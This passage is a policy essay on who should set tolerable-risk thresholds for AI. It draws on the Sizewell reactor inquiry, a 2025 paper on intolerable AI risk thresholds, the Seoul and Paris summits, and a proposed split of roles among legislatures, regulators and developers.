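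Public deliberation includes the people who would bear the risk. After a British public inquiry from 1983 to 1985 into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, the inspector recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, for public discussion. The regulator did so in 1988. For AI, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds through deliberation among many groups, with margins of safety for uncertain estimates. The consultations for the paper involved academics, companies, civil society and governments, which falls short of consulting the public.

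Whoever organises a deliberation can influence its outcome by choosing the participants, the experts and the question. People asked whether a model is riskier than its competitors may answer differently from people asked whether any company should build it. Deliberation is also slow. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would define thresholds for severe AI risks by the next summit, in Paris, but that summit produced no common thresholds.

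Legislatures, regulators and developers should divide the work. A legislature could decide which harms count, roughly what likelihood is acceptable and whether benefits can offset them, after a public deliberation that developers do not organise. A regulator could turn those decisions into numerical limits and testing rules, and update them as models change. Developers would still produce most of the risk estimates. People in other countries may face the same danger from a model released in California, but only an international agreement could give them a say.

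The European Commission could start sooner, because it already receives companies' criteria for acceptable risk. It could publish a comparison of these criteria, without the sensitive details, to show how widely they differ. But it should avoid adopting the average as the official limit. The committee that set workplace limits for chemicals seems to have done something similar by approving levels that industry was already achieving.
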